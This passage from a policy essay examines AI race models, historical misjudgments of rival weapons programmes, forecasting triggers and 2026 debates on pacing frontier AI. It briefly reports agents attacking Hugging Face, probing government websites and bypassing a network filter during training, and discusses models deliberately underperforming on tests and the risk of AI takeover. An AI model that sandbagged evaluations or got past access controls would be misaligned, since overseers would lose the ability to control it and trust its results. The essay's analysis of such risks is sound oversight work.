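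Somebody also has to check the figures. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will have access to systems and data comparable to that of employees. They could test the automation index with little effort by rating a random 300 of the 15,000 tasks themselves. This would let them estimate, to within about five percentage points, the share of tasks that Claude leads, and would expose any serious bias in Claude's grading. They would still depend on the company for access, and would need the freedom to publish results it disliked.

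Anthropic restated this plan in September. The auditors due under the White House accord have a different job, because none of the accord's milestones requires a company to measure how much of its research is done by AI.

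## Can better information make things worse?

Better information can make AI development more dangerous, especially when the leading projects are close together and a small advantage is likely to decide the race. Rivals can read Anthropic's figures on research automation as easily as governments can. A company that learns it is slightly behind may skip safety tests to catch up, and the leader may do the same to stay ahead. But secrecy has also led to costly races, because people who can't see a rival's progress often misjudge it.

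### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the chance that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

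Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below s − d, which is then also roughly what it can expect to gain. Undercutting pays only if

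s − d > (1 − e)s, that is, if s > d/e.

The leader can therefore set its safety level, s, as high as d/e (up to a maximum of 1) and still win, so it has no reason to choose a lower level. With a lead, d, of 0.3 and e = 1, s is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, s rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. With a lead of 0.1 and e = 1, the risk is 90%.

Armstrong and colleagues derive the same rule, then compare it with two cases in which teams know less. In the private case, each team knows only its own capability. In the no-information case, teams don't know even their own capability. Every capability between 0 and µ is equally likely. A team that drops all precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability if µ is 1, but only half of the largest possible gap if µ is 2.

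With no information, each of two equally cautious teams has an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety by a small amount z, its chance of winning rises by z/µ, which is worth s × e × z/µ. But it had a 50% chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds z to the risk, so the expected cost is z/2. The two balance at s = µ/(2e). In the private case, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(1 + e), so weaker teams take more risk. Both values again have a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

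| µ | Enmity | No information | Private | Known to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues find that having no information is always safest. But in the second row, teams that know about each other are safer than teams that know only about themselves. The paper acknowledges this, yet its conclusion that more information means more danger overstates the results.

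Two examples show how better information can raise or lower the risk. Suppose e is 1 and the teams' capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.45 and the risk is 55%. If both capabilities are known to both teams, the risk rises to 70%, because the leader discovers how close its rival is. Now suppose the capabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. If the leader knows only its own capability, which is low, it fears that it is behind, so it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the risk is 80%. Learning that it is ahead reassures it, and the risk falls to 70%.

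Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case resembled AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Developers now have scaling laws and years of test results, so that case is hardly an option any more. A more practical lesson is that extra competitors usually increase the risk. In the first row of the table, going from two teams to five raises it from 67% to 83% when all capabilities are known. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge.

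### When disclosure lowers the risk

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, whereas real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for this by making the winner partly random:

odds that the leader wins = exp(m × g)

Here g is the leader's advantage in score after both sides have chosen their precautions, and m is a parameter called decisiveness. With an advantage of 0.3, the leader wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

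In a simulation with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that disclosure was more dangerous than private information when m was above about 6, and safer when m was below that. When m is high, a tiny advantage could decide the race, so rivals who know they are close cut corners on safety. As m falls, luck matters more and a small cut in safety gains them little, so both quickly become more careful. When information is private, much of the danger comes from weak teams that fear they are behind, and these teams respond more slowly to a change in m. Disclosure can persuade weak teams that the race isn't worth running.

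Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a project and to rise as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what was required. On this view, openness helps at first and becomes dangerous near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to measure m, so a government would struggle to apply the advice.

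Whether secrecy or disclosure is safer depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Secrecy is safer if | Disclosure is safer if |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | A small advantage nearly decides the race | A team that is behind often wins |
| Gap | Rivals are close | Rivals are far apart |
| Enmity | High | Low |
| Value of cutting corners | It makes up for only small gaps in capability | It makes up for large gaps, and enmity is low |
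| Beliefs without disclosure | Rivals' guesses are right on average | Rivals overestimate each other |
| Knowledge of the danger | Teams already know how risky their AI is | Teams underestimate the risk and would learn from each other |
| Agreements | Rivals can't make one | Rivals could make one if they could check it |

The first four rows come from the two models. For the last three, both models assume the situation in the middle column, so they leave out some of the main reasons for sharing information. For example, a company that publicly reports a serious accident may make its competitors more careful without telling them much about who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

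The row on gaps is less certain than it looks. Dafoe asked in his research agenda whether close races are the most dangerous, and cited a model in which competition is most intense when the rivals are far apart. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which he later wrote with Stafford and Trager, a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this work as finding that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Proving to a bitter rival that it is far behind could therefore increase the risk.

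These conditions make some disclosures about AI more worrying than others. The top American companies have been at most two months apart, so an exact public ranking of their unreleased models could increase the pressure on all of them. Confirming the American lead of several months over China might calm American developers, but it might also make Chinese developers take more risks. Anyone can already compare released models, so these concerns are mainly about unreleased ones.

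### Three mistaken estimates

Rivals who lack information often hold confident but wrong beliefs. Suppose a team has a real lead of 0.6 but thinks it is 0.3. With e = 1, this mistake leads the team to cut its safety from 0.6 to 0.3, which raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%. American estimates of foreign weapons programmes include two famous errors of this kind and one in the opposite direction.

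Scientists such as Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard called for an American atomic bomb mainly because they feared a German one. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments chief and the physicists expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. The United States went ahead with the Manhattan Project, which used resources that could have gone to other war production. The project also brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, and secrets taken by Soviet spies sped up the Soviet bomb by perhaps a year or two. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

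The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that the scientists were right to urge a sprint given what they knew in 1942. Better intelligence might have changed their minds, but only if it had come early. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who observed that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after Germany was clearly losing.

After the war, American analysts made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), in October 1946 they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable, and they repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later, nearly four years before the most probable date.

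The analysts had relied on pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore, and they trusted Western export controls to keep it short of equipment. They also assumed that Soviet scientists would need about as long as American ones had. But in early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much was to produce uranium metal. The analysts saw that this implied a large programme, but concluded that there couldn't be one because the ore didn't exist. Other reports seemed to support them. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, an original document in the Atomic Archive, records that Soviet leaders had been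 seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947.

The mistake led officials to expect the American monopoly to last years longer than it did. It was the most prominent of the failures that led the CIA to close the office responsible in 1950. Its effect on the arms race is harder to judge. Burr writes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that Moscow had wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own programme, but American monitoring of radioactive debris revealed it. *Foreign Policy* dates the arms race's shift "into high gear" to the test, so accurate news of a close rival may have done more to speed up the race than the earlier error did.

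In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, a supposed lead known as the "missile gap". The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds by 1959, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". John F. Kennedy came to office promising to close the gap (Institute for Global Affairs, *Don't Mind the Missile Gap*, 2024). In 1961 American intelligence established that the Soviet Union had four such missiles, while the United States had about 40.

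By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented this build-up by credibly revealing its true strength. That seems too hopeful, because the United States built more than nine-tenths of those missiles after its government knew the truth. It may have ordered some of them before then, and officials kept the real figures from the public for years, which must have made the build-up harder to stop. Still, a correct estimate is much less useful once money, factories and election promises depend on the wrong one.

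AI is harder to observe than these weapons. Analysts could count missiles in photographs, but a picture of a data centre doesn't show how capable the model inside is. Training a new model in secret also leaves no trace comparable to the radioactive debris that the Soviet test spread across the North Pacific. Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says AI advances are fairly easy to fake, so a country could spend heavily trying to copy an ability that nobody has.

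Other differences make serious errors less likely. Companies sell most of their AI models, so rivals can test them every few months instead of waiting years for a single explosion. Estimates of models that companies keep internal can still be badly wrong. An AI forecast could also repeat the Soviet error by treating export controls as a firm limit on a rival's progress, when the rival may find another source of supply or a method that needs less of the restricted goods.

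### Forecasts that change events

Even a forecast based on good evidence can alter what it predicts. Moore's law, the best-known example, began as an observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. Sarma and colleagues describe how the chip industry then adopted it as a plan. Chip designers, equipment makers and their customers have to invest years ahead, and each needs the others to be ready at the same time. The industry's 1994 roadmap used Moore's law as its baseline, which gave these companies a common date. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep to that pace.

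AI forecasts could work in much the same way. If investors believe that AGI is near, they pay for more chips, and AGI may come sooner. The effect of extra investment alone is probably modest. If a forecast raised the annual growth of training compute from fivefold to sixfold, the capability that was 2.6 years away in the export-control example would arrive about two months earlier. A forecast that persuaded a government to start a crash programme could have a much larger effect.

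A forecast can also give people a reason to hurry. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that warnings of an arms race with China have become a justification for lower safety standards, and that this could weaken the United States. If the armed forces adopt unreliable AI because they fear falling behind, an enemy can exploit its flaws and so create the predicted disadvantage. The harm depends on how much reliability a country gives up for speed. A modest loss might be worth accepting if the rival really were about to gain a decisive advantage, so the accuracy of the warning matters a great deal.

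The effect of information also depends on who receives it. Dafoe recalls that American intelligence knew about Soviet progress before the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and that the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that it wasn't important. But once the public knew, officials could no longer ignore the information. Within months, public alarm had changed American technology policy and led to the creation of the research agency ARPA.

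Some forecasts prevent what they predict. If a warning about dangerous AI leads governments to take precautions that work, the disaster never happens and the forecaster appears to have been wrong, which makes it harder to score forecasts fairly. Sarma and colleagues also point out that pessimism about AI's progress can reduce investment or make people complacent. They add that shared expectations about timing can help people coordinate safety research and regulation.

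### Forecasters with a stake in the result

Many of the people who know most about AI benefit if others believe their forecasts. AI companies find it easier to raise money when investors think AGI is close, and to win looser rules when officials think a rival is catching up. Groups that warn about AI need donors to take the danger seriously, and well-known sceptics have reputations to protect. Estimates of the missile gap had a similar problem, because the Air Force, which produced the most alarming ones, was also going to operate the new missiles. The Army and Navy disagreed with its figures, but they were competing with it for money.

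Conflicts of interest can affect the data as well as the forecasts. According to Sarma and colleagues, OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed to it learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Independent testers often get lower scores than developers report.

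Sarma and colleagues disclose that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting of the RAND study containing these criticisms, while people directed the work and checked the facts. This doesn't discredit the study, just as a salary from an AI company doesn't make an employee's forecast false, but it does mean that readers should give more weight to evidence they can check than to the author's authority.

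### Remedies and their limits

Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations they make predictions about. Outside researchers would try to reproduce the influential models, challenge their main assumptions and compare their predictions with events. A few small teams produce most of these models, and nobody has systematically checked them. Spreading the work among universities, governments and charities in several countries would make it less likely that one funder or circle of friends shaped the forecasts.

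Independence doesn't make up for missing evidence. The analysts who predicted the Soviet bomb too late were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project, and they had no obvious reason to prefer a late date. The National Security Archive finds that their office focused too much on broader Soviet intentions to pay the bomb much attention. Independent AI forecasters can also know less than company staff about unreleased models, which are the ones most likely to surprise them.

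Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies pass sensitive data, such as how much of their research is automated, to regulators or evaluators through a trusted consortium. This could keep the data from competitors, which would be useful when a public ranking would be dangerous. However, a government may itself be in the race, and its officials could use the data to urge their own companies to move faster. Confidentiality would also prevent outsiders from correcting an exaggerated claim, as it did after 1961. One compromise would be to publish safety problems promptly but delay details of a company's position in the race.

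Emery-Xu and colleagues propose going further by offering technology or other benefits to countries that are far behind, in return for not racing. They compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states give up nuclear weapons and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The offer has to be generous enough for those countries to accept without helping them catch up. This would be difficult with AI because the same model can serve civilian and military purposes.

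Publishing error ranges costs less and would discourage people from planning around a single date, but the ranges are useful only if they are wide enough. The CIA's 1946 estimate gave a four-year range and warned that any such forecast was "at best educated guesswork", yet the true date fell outside it. Forecasters should also publish how often their earlier ranges contained the right answer.

In a race, an honest range for the size of the lead can raise the risk of disaster. Suppose a leader with e = 1 learns that its lead is between 0.1 and 0.5. If it plans for the middle of the range, the risk is 70%. If it plans for the worst case, as security officials often do, it assumes a lead of 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. Wide ranges are much less risky in estimates of dates and dangers, where planning for the worst usually means preparing earlier and taking more care.

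## Which findings should trigger a decision?

No finding available to governments today is reliable enough to justify a very drastic decision by itself. Several could justify less drastic decisions, and two independent findings that agree could justify much more. A trigger is an observation that people agree in advance will lead to a decision or an action. Agreeing in advance saves them from arguing over whether a result is serious when they need to act on it. Even people working closely on a technology can misjudge how soon it will arrive. Dafoe recalls that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers built their first aeroplane two years later.

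### Dafoe's six criteria

In the appendix to his research agenda, Dafoe lists what he wants from a forecasting target. The examples of failure here are invented.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | It points to an ability with economic, security or technical importance | A record at an obscure board game |
| Accurate | It appears when the important event is near, and not otherwise | A test that developers can pass by training for it |
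| Well specified | Anyone can see whether it has happened | "AI shows common sense" |
| Uncertain in the near term | Its chance is well away from 0% and 100% | An event with a 0.5% chance this year |
| Informative about the long term | People who forecast it well should also forecast distant events well | A score that depends on a passing fashion in research |
| Not a repeat | It adds something to the other indicators | A score of 80% on a test, listed beside 81% on the same test |

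Near-term uncertainty matters because it helps us tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50% chance and another gives it 10%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first by five to one. If they had said 1% and 0.2%, the event probably wouldn't happen, and that would shift the odds between them by less than 1%. But a finding can be a useful trigger for a decision even if it is unlikely, just as a smoke alarm is useful even though fires are rare.

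### How much a sign proves

An indicator's accuracy depends on how often it appears when the event is near and how often it appears when the event isn't. Together these rates show how far a sign should change an official's mind:

odds after the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if the event is near / chance of the sign if it isn't)

Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that AI is close to some dangerous ability, or odds of 1 to 9. Finding a sign that appears 90% of the time when AI is that close, and 10% of the time when it isn't, multiplies the odds by nine, to 1 to 1, or 50%. If the sign instead appears 30% of the time when AI isn't close, finding it only triples the odds, and the probability rises to 25%. Even if this weaker sign always appeared when AI was close, the probability would rise only to 27%, so testers would do better to reduce false alarms.

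A second sign as good as the 90-and-10 one would raise the probability from 50% to 90%, provided the two were independent. If the second sign only repeated the first, the probability would stay at 50%, which is why Dafoe wants indicators that don't overlap. If officials instead look for the 90-and-10 sign and don't find it, the probability falls from 10% to about 1%.

In the earlier example, a measure that costs 40 and averts a loss of 100 is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 40%. Only the better sign would justify that measure, but either sign would justify one that costs 10.

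Nobody knows these error rates for AI, because the events that matter most haven't happened. One substitute is to ask forecasters beforehand how a given result would change their forecasts. METR (2025) did this with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely faster AI progress would be given several hypothetical test results. Eighteen people are too few for firm conclusions, but the method makes forecasters say what a result would show before they have a reason to explain it away.

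### Artificial canaries

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, look for AI abilities on which many others depend, so that progress on one of them is a sign of more to come. The title refers to the canaries that coal miners used to warn them of bad air.

The method for identifying canaries starts with interviews. Machine-learning researchers aren't experts on what HLMI requires, so an interviewer asks them what their own methods can't yet do, and asks psychologists which human abilities machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone. The experts then map the milestones, drawing an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B. A canary is a milestone with many outgoing arrows, or a bottleneck on the way to something important.

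Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate this with election manipulation. People who run online campaigns might say that voters stop talking to an account once they realise it is automated. Language experts would then map the skills that a more convincing account needs, and might choose sentiment analysis (detecting feelings in text) as the canary. Regulators could follow research on sentiment analysis before campaigns used it on voters.

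They also tried the method on HLMI, which they define less strictly than the surveys do, as the level of an average adult in the thinking that economic tasks require. Using Cremer's interviews with 25 experts, they drew a map themselves and found three candidate canaries:

- representing concepts separately from particular examples, which they think underlies grammar and mathematical reasoning
- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it knew
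- reasoning about things that can't be seen, such as other people's intentions

None of these candidates comes with a test, so two experts could easily disagree about whether AI already has flexible memory. The candidates aren't well specified by Dafoe's standard. Cremer and Whittlestone call the map far from definitive. They also warn that it could show developers what to work on next, and that other abilities might follow a canary too quickly for anyone to respond.

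They would rather have false alarms than miss a warning, so they suggest a low bar for calling something a canary. That makes sense because they mainly want canaries to prompt closer monitoring and public debate. A low bar would be a poor basis for stopping a company's research.

### Four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | When it fires | How a developer could avoid it | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
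| Compute | Before or during training | Distil a larger model, or rely more on post-training | The developer exactly, outsiders roughly |
| Research automation | Before the stronger models that it helps to build | Rate its own tasks as less automated | The developer, and any evaluators it lets in |
| Tested capability | After training, ideally before any use | Make the model underperform in the test | The developer, and testers with access |
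| Incident | After something has gone wrong | Search its logs less carefully | The developer, and sometimes the victim |

The earliest triggers provide the weakest evidence of danger. A large training run may produce a harmless model, whereas an agent that has broken into a hospital's computers has demonstrated a dangerous capability. Tested capability is often the best compromise between early warning and strong evidence, but only if the results reflect what the model can do. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests two checks for deliberate underperformance. Testers could train the model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and automated auditors could search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to fail.

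In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity as a shared trigger. Developers would agree not to push models past a set score until they could monitor them well enough. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, gives OpenAI's scores as 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models (lower is better). These figures must be on another scale, because perplexity in the usual sense can't fall below 1. Pachocki didn't say what the first threshold should be. He concedes that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score, so a developer could respect the limit and still build something dangerous.

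A trigger must also fire early enough to be useful. If an ability grows by regular doublings, officials can work backwards from the level they fear:

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(time needed to respond / doubling time)

Suppose the danger begins when AI can complete tasks that take a person one working month, or 167 hours, and a response takes a year. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the trigger should come three doublings earlier, at about 21 hours. If officials could respond in four months, they could wait until 84 hours and would have much better evidence.

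### Could anyone measure RAND's triggers?

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of findings that should make governments reconsider any plan that assumes AGI will arrive late. One is AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own. The other is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The software trigger may soon be met without anyone being able to confirm it. If the 50% time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach two working weeks (80 hours) around the end of the year. The 80% horizon, which was 4 hours, would get there around August 2027 at the same rate. But 80 hours is far beyond what METR's current tasks can measure, and longer tasks are expensive to make. To time a skilled person on 20 three-week projects, testers would have to pay for more than a year of work.

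They would also have to define "complete". The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research papers without help, but reviewers rejected the results.

For the research trigger, the answer depends on the meaning of "substantially automated". Anthropic's index for August 2026 gives three possible answers:

| Meaning of "substantially automated" | Share of Anthropic's AI research | Has it passed half? |
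|---|---|---|
| AI does large parts of the task under close direction | Over 90% | Yes |
| AI completes most of the task while a person supervises | 26% | No |
| AI works without people | 0% | No |

Depending on the definition, this trigger has either been met already or is still some way off. A government could settle the question by choosing a definition and having outsiders rate a sample of tasks. It would also need separate figures from other companies, since an industry average could hide one that was far ahead.

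Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that trigger automatic responses. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They conclude that thresholds are hard to choose in advance and that the right response depends on circumstances. Their examples could equally support agreeing on consequences beforehand, because a milestone with no consequence is easy to ignore. As a compromise, officials could commit to making a public decision within, say, 30 days of a milestone, without specifying the decision in advance.

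### The debate on pacing

Pacing means controlling how fast the most capable AI improves. It became a serious political proposal in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Pachocki and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The signatories warned that automated research could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing.

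The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories asked for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, which probably made it easier for people with different views to sign.

The signatories addressed a government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would gain from cooperating. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws asked the companies not to wait for the federal government. Their statement, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on all frontier laboratories to agree on a pacing framework and set it up immediately.

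In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed a policy based on the idea. Officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety research, society's defences or serving customers. After hearing from companies and outside experts, CAISI would write the guidelines, which would also cover how much human oversight automated research needs.

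IFP doesn't think automation justifies such a shift yet, and it gives no numbers for the thresholds. Its 23 recommendations are mostly preparations that would be useful anyway. They include an annual budget of at least $84 million for CAISI, better intelligence on Chinese AI projects and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing.

The AI Futures Project has suggested actual numbers for American rules that could later become international ones.

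| Rule | Suggested level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to serving outside customers | Companies could prepare training data for later, and people could still improve efficiency |
| Fixed shares of compute | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | An outside firm could produce training data for the company |
| Age limit on AI used in AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
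| Ceiling on risk | Below 1% a month for each company | Companies would press the assessors for low estimates |

The age limit is attractive because it has little effect unless AI research is speeding up. At a four-month doubling time, a nine-month-old model has about a fifth of the time horizon of a new one. If the doubling time fell to one month, a model that old would have about a five-hundredth.

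The risk ceiling still allows a high cumulative risk of an irreversible AI takeover. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined 40% in 17 months. As an example, the AI Futures Project suggests that the United States might hold the risk to 40% while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed, but few voters would accept either risk.

### Objections to a slowdown

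Slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth. IFP takes this concern seriously but argues that automated research at a controlled pace could still be much faster than today's progress, and that the freed compute could help more people use existing models. Both points hold for a narrow limit on the riskiest research, but less so for a full pause.

Sceptics can also say that the danger is unproven. IFP reports that Anthropic's tests show faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed no recent speed-up as of August. A conditional rule partly answers this objection, because a threshold that nobody crosses imposes little burden. But the rule needs a measure with few false alarms, and nobody has one yet.

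The most common objection is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. Because followers tend to slow down when the leader does, ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. However, Chinese developers would keep what they had already learned, and nobody knows how fast they would progress if they caught up and had no one to follow. China also doesn't seem eager to join in. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China calls the idea a "Cold War tactic".

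Governments might also handle pacing badly. In their IFP report, Fist and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, especially if officials carry it out counterproductively. The AI Futures Project adds that a hostile government could use subjective risk ratings to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares of compute would be harder to abuse because they apply to every company equally.

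Other critics think the companies' own plans are too weak. In a second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that developers can make the risks very small by choosing well, and set out five elements as a minimum for legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example, and that even its standards are "woefully inadequate".

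### Have the companies kept to their triggers?

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it replaced that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The top American companies are at most two months apart, so this exception removes most of the original commitment. The change also shows that a trigger is weak if the company bound by it can rewrite it.

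Even so, Anthropic has since halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

OpenAI had also set a trigger in advance, a "Critical" level for dangerous abilities. The trigger led to tighter controls on GPT-6 Astra but didn't prevent its release. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the unreleased model had reached this level in cybersecurity. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the level. Two days later it began releasing Astra, limiting the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

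OpenAI has paused more work because of incidents than because of test results. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and any use that involved tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

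These were real pauses, but OpenAI decided when to start and end them. Even a company only two months ahead of its rivals can pause for two weeks and keep most of its lead, but it would lose that lead in a six-month pause. No company has yet accepted a pause that long because of a test result.

Governments have more power to enforce a trigger. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Both cases concerned access to finished models, which is much easier to police than training.

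### Matching the response to the finding

Since the available signs differ so much in accuracy, the response to each should differ in cost.

| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A training run passes a compute threshold | Require reports and independent tests |
| Independent testers confirm a dangerous ability | Restrict release and internal use until safeguards work |
| Audited figures show a sharp rise in research automation | Reassess plans at once and test internal models more often |
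| Testers confirm a dangerous ability and audits separately show research accelerating | Begin a legally required or negotiated slowdown |
| An agent causes a serious incident | Stop the activity concerned immediately |

The slowdown requires two findings based on separate evidence because it is the most disruptive response. Two tests by the same developer on the same model could share the same mistake. A pause after an incident can begin with much less evidence because it affects one activity at one company and is easy to reverse. The agreement should also specify what would end each restriction and who decides. Otherwise, the company under the most pressure to restart will judge whether it is safe to do so.
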